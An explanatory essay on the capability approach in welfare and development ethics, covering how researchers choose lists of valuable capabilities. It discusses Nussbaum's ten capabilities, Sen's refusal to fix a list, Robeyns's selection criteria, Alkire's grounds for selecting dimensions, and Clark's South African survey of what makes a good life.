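# Participatory and empirical methods for choosing lists of valuable capabilities

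## Capabilities and the problem of choosing a list

The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people's lives are going, and how well institutions serve them, by what people are able to do and be. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it. Researchers now use it in development studies, public health, education and welfare policy. It also shaped the United Nations' Human Development Reports, which compare countries on health and schooling as well as income.

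Sen developed the approach because he thought the usual measures of advantage measured the wrong things. Income is an unreliable guide because people differ in what they can do with the same money. A wheelchair user on an average income has to spend part of it on getting around, and still cannot enter a building that has only stairs. Reported happiness is unreliable because people who have long lived with hardship can learn to be content with little. Ingrid Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, describes survey evidence of the gap between income and living conditions. In Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi's analysis of a Chilean household survey, income by itself did not significantly predict shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition. A government that identified poor people by income alone could easily miss those who were ill, unschooled or badly fed.

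### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished, caring for a child or taking part in community life. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning.

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, illustrates the difference between a functioning and a capability by comparing Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India, with a starving victim of famine. Both are undernourished, so they have the same functioning in that respect, but only Gandhi had the capability to be well nourished, because he could have eaten and chose not to. An observer who recorded only their physical condition would miss this difference, which is the information that matters most for deciding who needs food.

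The word "real" in the definition excludes opportunities that exist only on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way of getting there. Opportunities also have to be available together, not just one at a time. An earlier version of the entry describes a poor single parent who could either take a job that feeds the family or stay at home and look after the children properly, but could not do both.

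Sen and Nussbaum make capability, rather than functioning, the political goal because this leaves people free to live in different ways. Nussbaum gives the example of the Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in political life. They can support everyone's right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their convictions. However, researchers can nearly always observe what people have achieved more easily than what they could have achieved, so many studies record functionings even when the researchers care about capabilities.

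### Why someone has to select

These definitions do not specify which capabilities matter. The abilities to travel, vote, pollute a river and choose between ten brands of washing powder are all capabilities in the plain sense of the word. A researcher comparing two villages cannot record every capability and has no reason to. She needs a capability list, which is the set of capabilities that a study, policy or theory treats as the ones that matter. Each entry on the list, such as health or education, is called a dimension.

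The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* distinguishes valuation, which settles which functionings matter and how much, from evaluation, which determines how far people have access to them. Any ambiguity in the valuation carries over into the evaluation. Some of the valuation can be postponed or skipped. Robeyns points out that every study has to select dimensions but need not weigh them against each other. For example, a historian can chart a country's health and schooling over a century without deciding how many years of school are worth a year of life, but she first has to choose health and schooling as the dimensions to chart.

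The choice of list partly determines a study's findings. Robeyns notes that the selected dimensions determine what researchers will observe and what they will not. For example, women as a group nearly always come out worse off than men on standard outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the verdict becomes less clear and needs further argument if the researcher adds the quality of people's social relationships and the chance to care for others in person. Two teams could measure the same population without error and still disagree because they started from different lists. An omission is also hard to detect afterwards, since an unmeasured dimension leaves no gap in the results. Sen describes leaving a capability off a list as giving it a weight of zero. If the list is meant to serve every purpose, that zero applies in every exercise and under all social conditions.

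Choosing a list requires moral as well as practical judgement, because some capabilities are bad. A researcher who studies domestic violence has to count a husband's ability to beat his wife as a capability, since she wants to know how prevalent it is, but nobody would put it on a list of capabilities for governments to expand. Robeyns favours this neutral use of the term, under which putting something on a list of capabilities to promote implies approval but merely calling it a capability does not.

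### Nussbaum's ten capabilities and Sen's refusal to fix a list

Nussbaum and Sen agree on most of what has been said so far and part company over the list. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, starts from the dignity of the human being and asks what a life worthy of that dignity requires. Her answer is ten central capabilities:

1. Life: being able to live out a life of normal length.
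2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: freedom of movement, safety from violent and sexual assault, and choice in sexual and reproductive matters.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: the free use of one's mind, with the education that this takes.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear stunting one's emotional growth.
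6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of the good and thinking critically about how to live.
7. Affiliation: living with and for others, and having the standing of an equal among them.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughter and recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: political participation, and property and work on equal terms with others.

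Nussbaum wants her list of ten capabilities to underlie constitutional guarantees, so that every citizen can claim each capability up to some threshold. In her view, a society that falls short on one of them is not fully just, however rich it is, and it cannot make up for the failure by doing better on another. She keeps the entries general so that each country can specify them for itself. Germany, for instance, may reasonably restrict speech in ways that would be too strict for the United States. She also treats the list as open to revision and has changed it over the years.

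Sen does not object to lists as such. He used short ones in his work on hunger with the economist Jean Drèze, and again when Mahbub ul Haq asked him in 1989 to help design what became the Human Development Index. He rejects a single list that theorists fix in advance for every purpose, without public discussion. His main reason is that purposes differ. The index covered very few capabilities because it had to work with the statistics that countries already collected, while a list of human rights has no such constraint. Social conditions also change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health, while today internet access matters to all Indians. Even where conditions stay the same, people can understand them better through argument. Sen's example is feminist economics, which drew attention to freedoms that earlier writers had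 barely recognised, such as freedom from fixed family roles. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) also warned against a "fixed and final" list that no progress in understanding could alter.

Nussbaum argues that if capabilities are freedoms and freedom is good, then without a list, the capability approach can't rule out a business's freedom to pollute, a man's freedom to harass women at work, or a husband's freedom to force sex on his wife. Robeyns (2005), in *The Capability Approach*, summarizes the objection that, as long as Sen commits himself to no list, someone could argue that any capability is valuable, including the capability to abuse one's power. According to Nussbaum, Sen replied in a public discussion in 2001 that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly, much as a man can use his strength to beat women. She found this unconvincing because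 an employer's freedom to discriminate by race is unjust by definition, so it makes little sense to call it good and blame only its use.

Nussbaum has the stronger argument on that narrow point, because anyone who applies the approach to justice has to say that some freedoms count and others do not. Her examples do not establish that a philosopher has to make that choice or that one list will suit every purpose, and the question of whether philosophers or the public should decide remains open. Neither position removes the practical difficulty of choosing. Robeyns observes that Sen leaves the selection to democratic processes without explaining how they would work or what would guarantee fair representation. Nussbaum's entries are so general that much depends on how local people specify them, and an undemocratic local process could specify them badly. Both positions therefore need a selection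 procedure, a set of stated steps for deciding what goes on a list.

### Adaptive preferences

The obvious way to choose a list is to ask the people it affects. The standard worry is that their answers may reflect adaptive preferences, which are preferences or judgements that people have lowered to fit the poor options they have had. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated the idea with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In a 1985 passage reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen describes beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives who come to terms with their situation, so that their deprivation hardly shows in measures of happiness or satisfied desire.

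Modest wishes alone do not show that a person's preferences are adaptive. Robeyns quotes a stricter definition by the philosopher Serene Khader, under which an adaptive preference must conflict with the person's basic flourishing, have formed under conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and be one that we do not think the person would have formed under better conditions. If someone has had every opportunity and prefers a simple life, that preference does not meet the definition.

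Capability theorists originally pointed to the resignation of poor people to criticize rival theories that measure welfare by satisfaction. If a government uses that measure, the resigned poor will look well off and get less help. But the same problem arises when researchers ask deprived people which capabilities should count. Robeyns warns that a group brought up to have low ambitions may leave a capability off its list because its members believe they could never have it, even if they could, perhaps after some social change. This could be worse than a misleading answer about satisfaction. If an ill woman says her health is fine, one measurement of health is distorted, but if a group leaves health off the list, researchers won't measure it at all.

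People who have adapted to their circumstances will not necessarily give a distorted account of what matters. A woman who has adapted may well still name health among the most important things in life. But there is evidence that adaptation affects people's goals as well as their contentment. In an analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study that Robeyns discusses, Tania Burchardt found that young people's aspirations depended on their socio-economic background and experience. David Clark, who reviewed the evidence for development studies, concluded that it gave only limited support to the adaptation argument and was hard to interpret. The risk of distortion is therefore real but its size is uncertain, which is a reason to test people's answers for adaptation rather than to stop asking. Theorists have blind spots too, as Sen's example from feminist economics shows.

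### Four bodies of work on selection

Four bodies of work illustrate different parts of the task. Robeyns proposed criteria for researchers who have to draw up a list themselves, and her work illustrates the first step, which is to state the list's purpose and the procedure for choosing it. Clark's survey of people in South Africa about what makes a good life shows how to gather answers from individuals, both through open questions that people answer in their own words and through closed questions about items the researcher has named. Sabina Alkire, a development economist, worked with groups in Pakistan, and her work shows how people can reason about their values together, with a facilitator who leads the discussion and records its results. The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit show how to test a list that a theorist has already written. They used Nussbaum's list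 in interviews about disadvantage and revised it in response to what they heard.

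## Stating the purpose and the selection procedure

Before researchers choose any dimensions, they have to decide what the capability list is for, who will use it, and how much time, money and data they have. A list that suits a constitution may be useless to someone planning a village clinic. Robeyns holds that the purpose of the exercise and the constraints the researcher takes as given determine which selection procedure is suitable.

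### Purpose and constraints

A list of capabilities might be used to construct a theory of justice, compare countries, reform a school curriculum or assess the effects of a law, and each purpose requires its own standard of justification. A person assessing her own life can include whatever matters to her, but a theorist of political justice also has to ask whether the government should be concerned with it. Someone who uses capabilities to work out what morality requires of everyone has to show that her principles bind people categorically, which is much harder than showing that they are reasonable proposals for public debate.

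The intended audience is part of the purpose. Fellow academics care about small distinctions, while policy makers have less time to read and need accessible ideas. Robeyns complains that many publications on capabilities never state their purpose. She thinks this does more harm in the capability approach than in rival approaches, because scholars from many disciplines use it and end up talking past each other.

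Researchers can also include an item in a study for different reasons. Alkire (2008), in *Choosing Dimensions*, imagines a poor rural community that believes good cricketers grow into more productive workers. Researchers testing that belief would measure cricket skills as a possible means of reducing poverty. If the village school taught cricket, its evaluators would measure the same skills as an intended result. Neither study would show that being bad at cricket is a form of poverty. Alkire asks which dimensions make up poverty itself, which she understands as a lack of valuable capabilities. Researchers who lose sight of that question can easily list means of reducing poverty instead of its dimensions.

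Robeyns describes what research would look like without constraints. Scholars from different disciplines would work together and understand one another, they would have unlimited time and money, and no social, psychological or political obstacle would limit what they could ask in a survey. Real projects fall well short of this, and sometimes researchers can only pick from the dimensions that an existing database covers. Robeyns accepts this but warns against treating the selection as a mechanical or technocratic exercise.

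Purpose and constraints can conflict. A ministry may want a list of residents' own priorities but have only six weeks and no budget for interviews. It can find more time or present the list as its officials' working assumption. If it publishes the officials' guesses as the residents' priorities, it misleads everyone who relies on the list.

### The five criteria

In *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, Robeyns (2003) argued against a definitive list of capabilities and instead proposed five criteria for selecting them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she claims that procedures that meet these criteria give an evaluation epistemic, academic and political legitimacy. The criteria mostly govern how researchers draw up and present a list, so two teams could satisfy all five and still produce different lists.

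The most basic criterion, explicit formulation, requires researchers to write the list down, discuss it and defend it, which includes explaining why they think people value the things on it and have reason to. Otherwise the list may exist only implicitly, in the choice of variables. A reader can suspect that an article fails this criterion when it moves straight from general remarks about wellbeing to results on, say, income and schooling, without claiming that these are the things that matter. According to Alkire, poverty researchers usually choose dimensions without giving their reasons, which leaves readers with no basis for trusting or disputing the choice.

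Under the criterion of methodological justification, researchers have to do more than state the entries on their list. They also have to describe the method that produced it and defend that method as suitable for the task. Otherwise a choice made for convenience can look like a finding about what people value. Readers should be able to tell whether the dimensions came from a participatory exercise, a survey, a theory or whatever the data set contained. An author who reports that she held six focus groups still has to explain why those groups could represent the population she writes about.

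Sensitivity to context means that a list's level of abstraction should fit the discussion the researcher wants to join. Nussbaum's "senses, imagination and thought" works in an argument about constitutional principles, where each country will fill in the detail. A local council deciding which bus routes to keep needs something closer to "being able to reach a doctor without a car". It is a mistake to take a list from one kind of discussion and use it unchanged in another. One sign of this mistake is that the intended users cannot tell what would count as doing well or badly on an entry. Alkire omits this criterion when she restates the proposal, listing only four criteria. Yet she argues against a single list of poverty dimensions for a similar reason. Such a list would help to improve international surveys, but it would be no use to a kitchen garden project in Bolivia.

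Under the criterion of different levels of generality, researchers making a list for empirical work or policy should proceed in at least two stages, first drawing up an ideal list and then adjusting it for limits on data, measurement and political feasibility. This keeps the available data from determining which capabilities count as important. A reader should be wary when every dimension matches a variable in the data set and the authors mention no others they would have liked to include.

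Finally, exhaustion and non-reduction require that the list include every important element and that no element be reducible to another, though entries may overlap. Economic assessments may fail the first requirement by ignoring capabilities outside the market economy, such as caring for relatives. Reducible entries lead to double counting. A study that lists both "being adequately nourished" and "avoiding malnutrition" will record one shortage of food as two deprivations. A reader can detect this by asking whether anyone could lack one of the two capabilities while having the other. The best check for omissions is to compare the list with other lists and with the complaints of the people it covers.

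This last criterion is also the weakest test, because applying it requires a view of what is important, and none of the five provides one. Two researchers who disagree about whether religion matters can each declare their own list complete.

### Drafting an ideal list before a feasible one

Researchers keep the two stages apart because constraints change. Knowledge grows, research methods improve, and a policy that is politically impossible today may become possible later. An ideal list records the dimensions that researchers cannot yet measure, so they know which ones to add when better data appear.

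A team comparing the lives of women and men in one country might include control over one's own time in its ideal list, then find that the national survey records hours of paid work but not housework. The team must then drop the dimension from its feasible list or use a poor substitute. Robeyns recommends that researchers in this position name the dimension they could not measure and, if possible, offer an informed guess about how it would have changed the results. If smaller studies show that women in the country do most of the housework, the team can warn that its results probably understate women's disadvantage.

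Alkire adds that a published gap also gives researchers grounds to press for "more and better data". Sen similarly expects that once researchers accept capabilities as the thing to evaluate, they will develop new priorities and methods for collecting data. Not every gap is worth closing, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may find it invasive when researchers collect detailed information about their lives and disabilities.

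In practice the feasible list tends to dominate the ideal one. Ballon, in *The selection of functionings and capabilities*, surveyed twenty quantitative applications of the capability approach in welfare economics. Researchers had chosen dimensions using normative views, quantitative methods or surveys, and the available data restricted all three. According to *Measuring Gender Inequality Using the Capability Approach* (2020), empirical measures of gender inequality also still lag behind the conceptual discussion. The ideal list may become a formality, because readers will mostly remember the numbers, which cover only the dimensions that researchers could measure. The informed guess about missing dimensions is therefore more important than it may look.

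### A list for gender inequality in Western societies

Robeyns used the criteria to draw up her own list. Her purpose was to find out what difference it makes to study inequality in terms of capabilities rather than incomes. She later said that this purpose called for a method that made her value judgements explicit but stayed close to existing practice in the social sciences.

Robeyns began by brainstorming a list without regard to data or feasibility. She then checked the draft against academic, political and grassroots writing on gender inequality, compared it with other lists of capabilities, and discussed it with other people. The resulting list has fourteen entries, most of which have a counterpart among Nussbaum's ten, though often only as part of a broader entry.

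| Entry | What a person is able to do or be | Closest match among Nussbaum's ten |
|---|---|---|
| Life and physical health | live a life of normal length in good health | Life; bodily health |
| Mental wellbeing | be mentally healthy | Emotions, in part |
| Bodily integrity and safety | be safe from violence | Bodily integrity |
| Social relations | belong to social networks, give and receive support | Affiliation |
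| Political empowerment | take part in political decisions and have a fair share of influence | Control over one's environment |
| Education and knowledge | get an education, use and produce knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought |
| Domestic work and non-market care | raise children and look after others | None |
| Paid work and other projects | hold a job or pursue projects, including artistic ones | Control over one's environment |
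| Shelter and environment | have a home in safe and pleasant surroundings | Bodily health, for shelter |
| Mobility | get from place to place | Bodily integrity |
| Leisure activities | enjoy leisure | Play |
| Time-autonomy | decide how to use one's time | None |
| Respect | receive respect and dignified treatment | Affiliation |
| Religion | live by a religion, or not | Practical reason; senses, imagination and thought |

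In Pomona College's *Capabilities and Gender Inequality* (2017), a set of course notes on the article, the instructor remarks that the two lists are quite similar despite the disagreement over method. The differences mostly reflect the lists' purposes. Nussbaum can put political participation, property and employment under one heading because she wants a general basis for constitutional guarantees. A study of gender inequality has to separate paid work from politics and include unpaid care and control over one's time, because women and men divide their days quite differently between jobs, housework and children. Robeyns does not list relations with other species, which would do little to distinguish women's situation from men's.

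Even so, one detail on the list fits its purpose badly. Robeyns includes the capability of being born in the first entry. The Pomona College notes point out that this is an odd capability, since nobody chooses whether to be born. The instructor traces it to Sen's work on "missing women". In 1990 he observed that South Asia, West Asia and China had about 94 women for every 100 men, while regions where both sexes receive similar care have about 105. He calculated from this that well over 100 million women were missing in Asia and North Africa, partly because they got less care than men. Robeyns knew of no sign of gender bias in the chances of being born in Western societies, so the item made no difference to her comparison.

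She then reviewed empirical studies relevant to the list. Women were worse off than men on some dimensions, better off on a few and about equal on others, and the evidence on the rest was inconclusive. An income comparison could not have produced such a mixed result.

The studies, however, recorded what women and men had achieved, while the list is about what they are able to achieve. To infer one from the other, Robeyns assumed that women and men as groups have the same distribution of preferences. On this assumption, unequal achievements are a sign of unequal opportunities, and anyone who disagrees has to give a plausible reason why one group would systematically choose differently. More women than men choose domestic and care work over paid work, but Robeyns does not accept this as such a reason, because women make that choice when good jobs are harder for them to get.

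Some readers think this assumption settles too much in advance. Pomona College's *Capabilities and Gender*, another set of notes on the article, records a student's suspicion that Robeyns assumes everyone would want male roles if nothing had distorted their preferences. The class also considered that women might reasonably prefer a good social life to a demanding career. The objection has little force for health or safety, which hardly anyone would choose to do without, but more for paid work, where people with the same opportunities could well want different things. Inferring capabilities from achievements in paid work therefore requires evidence about what women and men value, and the article's procedure did not involve collecting any.

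### Whether the criteria require consultation

A researcher could meet all five criteria without speaking to anyone her list is about. She could publish the entries, explain that they came from her reading, state them at the right level of abstraction, draft an ideal version first, and include everything she considers important. The instructor in the second set of Pomona College notes doubts that Robeyns's method differs much from Nussbaum's. Both present a list to highly educated audiences, amend it in response to feedback, and repeat. The 2017 notes are more favorable and credit Robeyns with a diverse array of collaborators, but collaborators and seminar audiences are not a cross-section of women in Western societies.

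Robeyns counts participatory, deliberative and democratic methods among the available procedures and notes that capability researchers use them widely, but she thinks that whether a study needs them depends on its purpose. An academic comparison can rely on the ordinary methods of social science, provided that the researcher selects dimensions in a way that minimises bias. Checking a draft list against other people's lists and writings helps to do this. In *Critiques and Debates*, a chapter of her 2017 book, she sets out Sen's view that the people a policy will affect should decide which capabilities count for it. She concludes that anyone who uses the approach for policy has to draw on theories of public deliberation and participation.

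This is a good defence of the gender study, which set out to compare two ways of measuring inequality and did not tell any government what to do. It is a weaker defence of the criteria, which are claimed to confer political legitimacy. Methodological justification comes closest to requiring consultation, since a scholar who wrote a policy list alone would struggle to defend that method. But the criteria do not specify who judges the defence. Publication makes a researcher answerable to her readers, who can object, but the people affected by a poverty policy seldom read academic journals. She needs a step beyond the five criteria to become answerable to them. A ministry can also use an academic list to set a budget years later, and nothing in the list will show that its author never intended that use.

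### Alkire's five grounds for selecting dimensions

Robeyns asks researchers to justify their method but does not prescribe one. Alkire surveyed what researchers do and found that most rely on one or more of five grounds: existing data, assumptions, public consensus, deliberation, and evidence about people's values. Her survey is about poverty research but applies more widely.

Selecting dimensions by existing data is quick and cheap, and sometimes sufficient. The economists François Bourguignon and Satya Chakravarty, for example, tested a new index of multidimensional poverty on Brazilian income and education data. They made no recommendations about Brazil, so it did not matter whether Brazilians would have chosen those two dimensions. For other purposes the method fails, because good data can exist on unimportant things. Alkire points out that wheat prices would have met the Human Development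 Index's need for comparable figures from most countries. The index's designers also had to argue that what they measured was important.

Their argument rested on the assumption that people everywhere value survival, income and basic education. Researchers often make such assumptions, based on their own experience or on a theory. For example, the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci hold that wellbeing depends on competence, autonomy and relatedness, and a researcher who accepts their theory can take her dimensions from it. Alkire places Nussbaum's list at least partly in this category, because the public has not debated it as much as it has debated human rights. Assumptions save time, but they may be wrong, and academic convention can keep a wrong one in use for years. Alkire recommends publishing the assumption and inviting criticism, as the designers of the index did, who received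 plenty of criticism and also proposals for improvement.

A list that already commands some public consensus has more authority than one researcher's view. Alkire's examples are human rights, the Millennium Development Goals (the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty by 2015), and the Sphere standards, which humanitarian agencies began drawing up in 1997 to regulate their own work in disasters. Such lists stay fairly stable, so researchers can use them to compare places and years, and they are ready to use in an emergency when there is no time to consult anyone. However, heads of state agreed to the Millennium Development Goals, and aid agencies agreed to the Sphere standards. Poor people may have had no part in either and may not share their priorities. Consensus lists can also be inflexible and hide disagreement.

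In deliberation, the people concerned discuss what matters to them, give each other reasons and revise the results over time. Alkire, who has used such methods in Pakistan, regards this as the ideal way to select dimensions when it works well, but it often does not. Local elites can take over the discussion, and people who distrust each other may say little about their real values. The process is expensive, hard to repeat and unlikely to be feasible on a large scale. Different groups will also choose different dimensions, as will the same group in different years, so the results cannot be compared. Alkire advises against relying on deliberation where participants are deeply unequal or violence is a threat.

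Researchers can instead study evidence about people's values, using sources such as the World Values Survey, data on what consumers buy, or *Voices of the Poor*, a World Bank project that gathered poor people's views on poverty and wellbeing. This is useful when conflict makes direct discussion impossible and a third party has to infer what each side cares about. But people become objects of study, with no opportunity to correct a researcher who misreads them, and a survey may have missed the relevant population. Alkire would therefore use such evidence to inform a discussion among the people concerned, not as the sole basis for a list.

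Other scholars divide the methods more finely. The philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov counts ten in the literature, including narratives, statistical analysis and critical theory. Alkire's classification has the advantage of showing each method's requirements and limits. A researcher can use existing data, assumptions and consensus lists from her desk, but none of them guarantees that she has heard from the people concerned. Deliberation and new evidence about values require fieldwork, and the results depend heavily on whom she asks and how she words the questions. Most projects will need two or three methods together, and Alkire recommends going back and forth between them. A team might start from human rights, ask residents which are most urgent where they live, and only then look for indicators in the existing data.

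## Surveying individuals with open and closed questions

In March 1998 the development researcher David Clark and two teams of interviewers asked poor people in two South African communities what makes a good life. In *Visions of Development* (2002), his book on the results, Clark set out to build a list of valuable capabilities directly on the respondents' values and experience. In his method, which he called "empirical philosophy", the researcher compares philosophers' accounts of the good life with what ordinary people say they value, and revises the accounts where the two differ.

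### Why Clark preferred fieldwork to Greek texts

Clark (2002), in *Development ethics*, argued that philosophers had thought more carefully than economists about what a good life is, but had never tested their theories against the values of ordinary people. He thought this was partly because philosophers are not usually trained to run surveys.

Clark mainly criticized Nussbaum. Her papers up to 1995 developed a "thick vague" theory of the good, which describes what a good life contains but leaves the details to each society. Clark objected that she took it almost entirely from Greek myths and Aristotle, and he dismissed her method as unscientific storytelling. He also thought it paternalistic, because she seemed to imply that people ought to live as her list describes. Researchers who ask poor people directly are less likely to impose the values of a foreign elite.

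Robeyns (2003), in a review of *Visions of Development*, replied that Clark was criticising an outdated version of Nussbaum's approach. By 2000 Nussbaum had moved away from Aristotle, revised her list substantially and answered the charge of paternalism at length. She had also made clear that governments should promote capabilities rather than functionings. Robeyns thought that this undermined most of Clark's criticisms.

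In a note in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark (2005) maintained that even the newer list owed more to Aristotle and the Greeks than to concrete studies of what people value. This supports his complaint about the list's origins but not the charge of paternalism, on which Robeyns is right. Her criticism does not weaken the case for fieldwork, because a list that a philosopher has revised after discussion with colleagues may still omit things that matter to people in a township. Robeyns herself agreed that the capability approach needed empirical philosophy of this kind.

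Clark did not claim that asking people guarantees a good list. They may know too little about other ways of living, hide preferences that embarrass them, or give answers they hope will bring government money. His rule was to take answers at face value unless there were clear grounds to think they were distorted.

### The two communities and the sample

Clark chose the sites because they differed in culture, race and occupation. Wallacedene was a new urban township about 30 kilometres from the centre of Cape Town. Most of its residents were black African migrant workers and their families, who had come to look for jobs. Murraysburg was a small, isolated village near where the Northern, Eastern and Western Cape provinces meet. Most villagers were Coloured, an official South African category mainly for people of mixed ancestry. Unemployment was high, and those with jobs in the village typically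 worked as domestic servants, farm hands, contractors or municipal workers.

The teams interviewed 157 people, roughly half in each place. Clark used random sampling so that neither the interviewers nor local leaders could choose who was interviewed. He deliberately kept the sample small and used experienced interviewers, whom he had trained to draw out people's views of a good life. He thought this would produce better evidence than hasty surveys of closed questions. He also distrusted standard group exercises, in which powerful participants can influence what others say.

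The sample is too small to give precise percentages. With about 78 people in each place, if half of all residents held some view, the share in the sample could easily fall anywhere between 39% and 61%. Researchers can therefore use the survey to identify the reasons people give and the views nearly everyone shares, but not to detect small differences between the township and the village. The sample also cannot represent South Africa as a whole, although Clark pointed to other studies in southern Africa and elsewhere with similar results.

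### Three kinds of question and their order

Each interview began with a general open question about what makes a good life, and the interviewer suggested no answers. Only this part of the interview can show what people think of unprompted, including things that no theorist has listed.

The interviewer then named items such as education, employment and economic resources, and asked whether the person valued each one and why. Although the researcher chose the items, people gave their reasons in their own words. Their reasons matter because most of the items are means to something else, and a capability list should contain what people achieve with them.

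Finally, people rated a long list of goods, services and capabilities, along with some of their properties, as essential, valuable, unimportant or undesirable. Since everyone judged the same list, Clark could look for consensus, which he could not do with the open answers. If 40 people mention friendship unprompted, the researcher does not know what the other 117 think of it. People could also use the four ratings to distinguish things they could not do without from things they merely liked, and to reject an item outright.

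The order of the questions matters. If an interviewer first reads out a list that includes health, friendship and freedom, and then asks what makes a good life, the respondent may simply repeat the list. Asking the open question first avoids this and does little harm to the ratings that follow.

Asking the open question first also lets researchers check people's answers for consistency. Suppose a man doesn't mention education in his open answer but later rates it essential. He may have taken it for granted, or he may be agreeing with the interviewer out of politeness. He may also have given up hope of getting any, which would be a sign of adaptation. The researcher can't tell from the two answers alone which explanation is correct.

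### What people valued

Clark (2003) found in *Concepts and Perceptions of Human Well-being* that people in the two communities largely shared a vision of the good life, and that this vision was not fundamentally at odds with most of the capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum propose. This is some evidence against the suspicion that their lists express only the values of Western academics, but it is not very strong, because hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that health or education is unimportant. The survey is more informative about what the theorists had neglected, which Clark identified as the practical side of survival in poor countries, states of mind, and some of the "better things" in life, such as recreation.

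People attached great importance to recreation. In several of the shacks he visited, Clark saw a colour television or hi-fi system but little decent furniture. People said television helped them relax, took their minds off their worries and gave them something to share with family and friends. A surprisingly large number also said they learned from it. Others valued watching sport for the excitement and anticipation, and one man valued it for the chance to gamble on the result.

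Clark's finding suggests that recreation deserves more attention than development theorists had given it. Robeyns reports the finding as showing that recreation is missing from Nussbaum's theory, which is too strong because one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities is play, which includes recreation.

Many people also valued status, prestige, success and pride. Most said that sport was worth taking part in partly for the status it brings. Teenagers and young adults wanted good clothes to look attractive and fashionable, and people associated a good house with pride as well as shelter. These answers fit badly with Nussbaum's early, Aristotelian account, which concentrates on living well in a more virtuous sense. A researcher who finds that people value status may also still have good reason to leave it off a list of entitlements. A government can make everyone healthier, but it cannot give everyone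 high status, because one person's high status depends on other people having less.

The states of mind that people valued included happiness, pleasure, excitement and peace of mind. Sen called being happy a "momentous functioning", but Clark complains that Sen then paid it little attention. Nussbaum did not want to treat pleasure as a separate functioning, because she thought it accompanies other activities and cannot be pursued on its own. Clark would count valuable states of mind as functionings in their own right. He thinks a list should include them, and that someone who is healthy and educated but miserable lacks something the other entries do not cover.

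One of the reported findings has no basis in the interviews. Clark writes that most people valued playing sport because it develops team spirit, but he admits in a note that he forgot to ask about this and thought it clear that most people probably would value it. The slip is minor, but it shows how easily a researcher can add a plausible reason of his own to the ones people gave.

### From Coca-Cola to functionings

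Clark's treatment of Coca-Cola illustrates how the question "why do you value it?" leads from a good to a functioning. He used Sen's distinction between a good, its characteristics and the functionings it makes possible. A good has the same characteristics whoever owns it. A bicycle, for example, has the characteristic of providing transport even if a disability prevents its owner from achieving the functioning of getting around on it.

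When interviewers asked people why they valued Coca-Cola and other soft drinks, respondents gave reasons that point to several different functionings, even though "having Coca-Cola" would not normally be on a list of valuable capabilities.

| Reason people gave | Characteristic of the drink | Functioning |
|---|---|---|
| It is cool and refreshing | Supplies liquid | Quenching thirst |
| It is clean and healthy | Hygienic and safe to drink | Avoiding illness |
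| It relieves stomach ache, wind or diarrhoea | Possibly medicinal | Relief from minor ailments |
| They like the taste and the fizz | Enjoyable | Experiencing pleasure |
| It is popular, or the top brand | Fashionable | Being fashionable |

Enjoyment came well ahead of the other reasons. A researcher who assumed that people buy drinks for nourishment or to quench their thirst would have missed the main reason. The reasons also have different practical implications. If people buy Coca-Cola because it is clean, a government could meet that need by making the tap water safe, but this would do nothing for those who buy it for pleasure.

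A few people rejected these drinks as unhealthy, addictive or too acidic. The evidence about fashion comes partly from direct questions, and agreeing with a reason the interviewer suggests is weaker evidence than volunteering it. When interviewers asked whether people valued Coca-Cola for being fashionable or gaining status, several were reluctant to agree, although more than two-fifths of teenagers, of young adults and of men did.

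Interviewers sometimes need to ask "why" more than once. Nearly everyone in the survey preferred travelling by car to cycling, and most ranked being able to travel further, faster and more efficiently as the main reason. Others mentioned comfort, safety, happiness, respect from their peers, or not having to depend on unreliable public transport. But travelling further is mostly useful for something else, such as reaching a job or visiting relatives. An interviewer who asks why again, rather than just recording mobility, may learn that the person wants to see her family more often. By contrast, people may want respect from their peers for its own sake.

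### Robeyns's objection to the opening question

Robeyns thought the wording of the opening question had largely determined the answers. It asked people to think about "the things that make a good life" and explained that "these items" could be things they already had, or things they needed, wanted or desired. In her view, this asks for the commodities a person needs to live well, not the dimensions of a good life, so she was not surprised that people talked about jobs, housing, education and income and played down functionings such as being healthy. She suggested that focus groups or in-depth interviews might have been more suitable.

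"Items" that one has, needs or wants suggests possessions much more than "things" does, since people often say that health and family are the most important things in life. Clark's 2005 article paraphrases the question as one about the most important "aspects" of a good life, which is better wording. If interviewers used both versions, the fault is smaller, though the explanation that Robeyns quotes would still have steered people towards possessions.

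The later "why" questions partly make up for the wording of the first question. If someone says that a good life requires a house, and later explains that she values housing for safety, privacy and peace of mind, the researcher learns about three functionings from one commodity. Robeyns mentions the "why" questions in her review but does not consider whether they make up for the first question's wording.

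However, the interviewers asked "why" about items that Clark had chosen, so the answers cannot recover what people would have mentioned in response to a better opening question. This matters most for functionings that need no commodities. Clark observes that a person can be loved or cared for without owning anything, and asking why people value housing or soft drinks would not reliably bring up love or care. The final ratings covered capabilities directly and could fill some of the gaps, but only with capabilities that Clark had already thought of.

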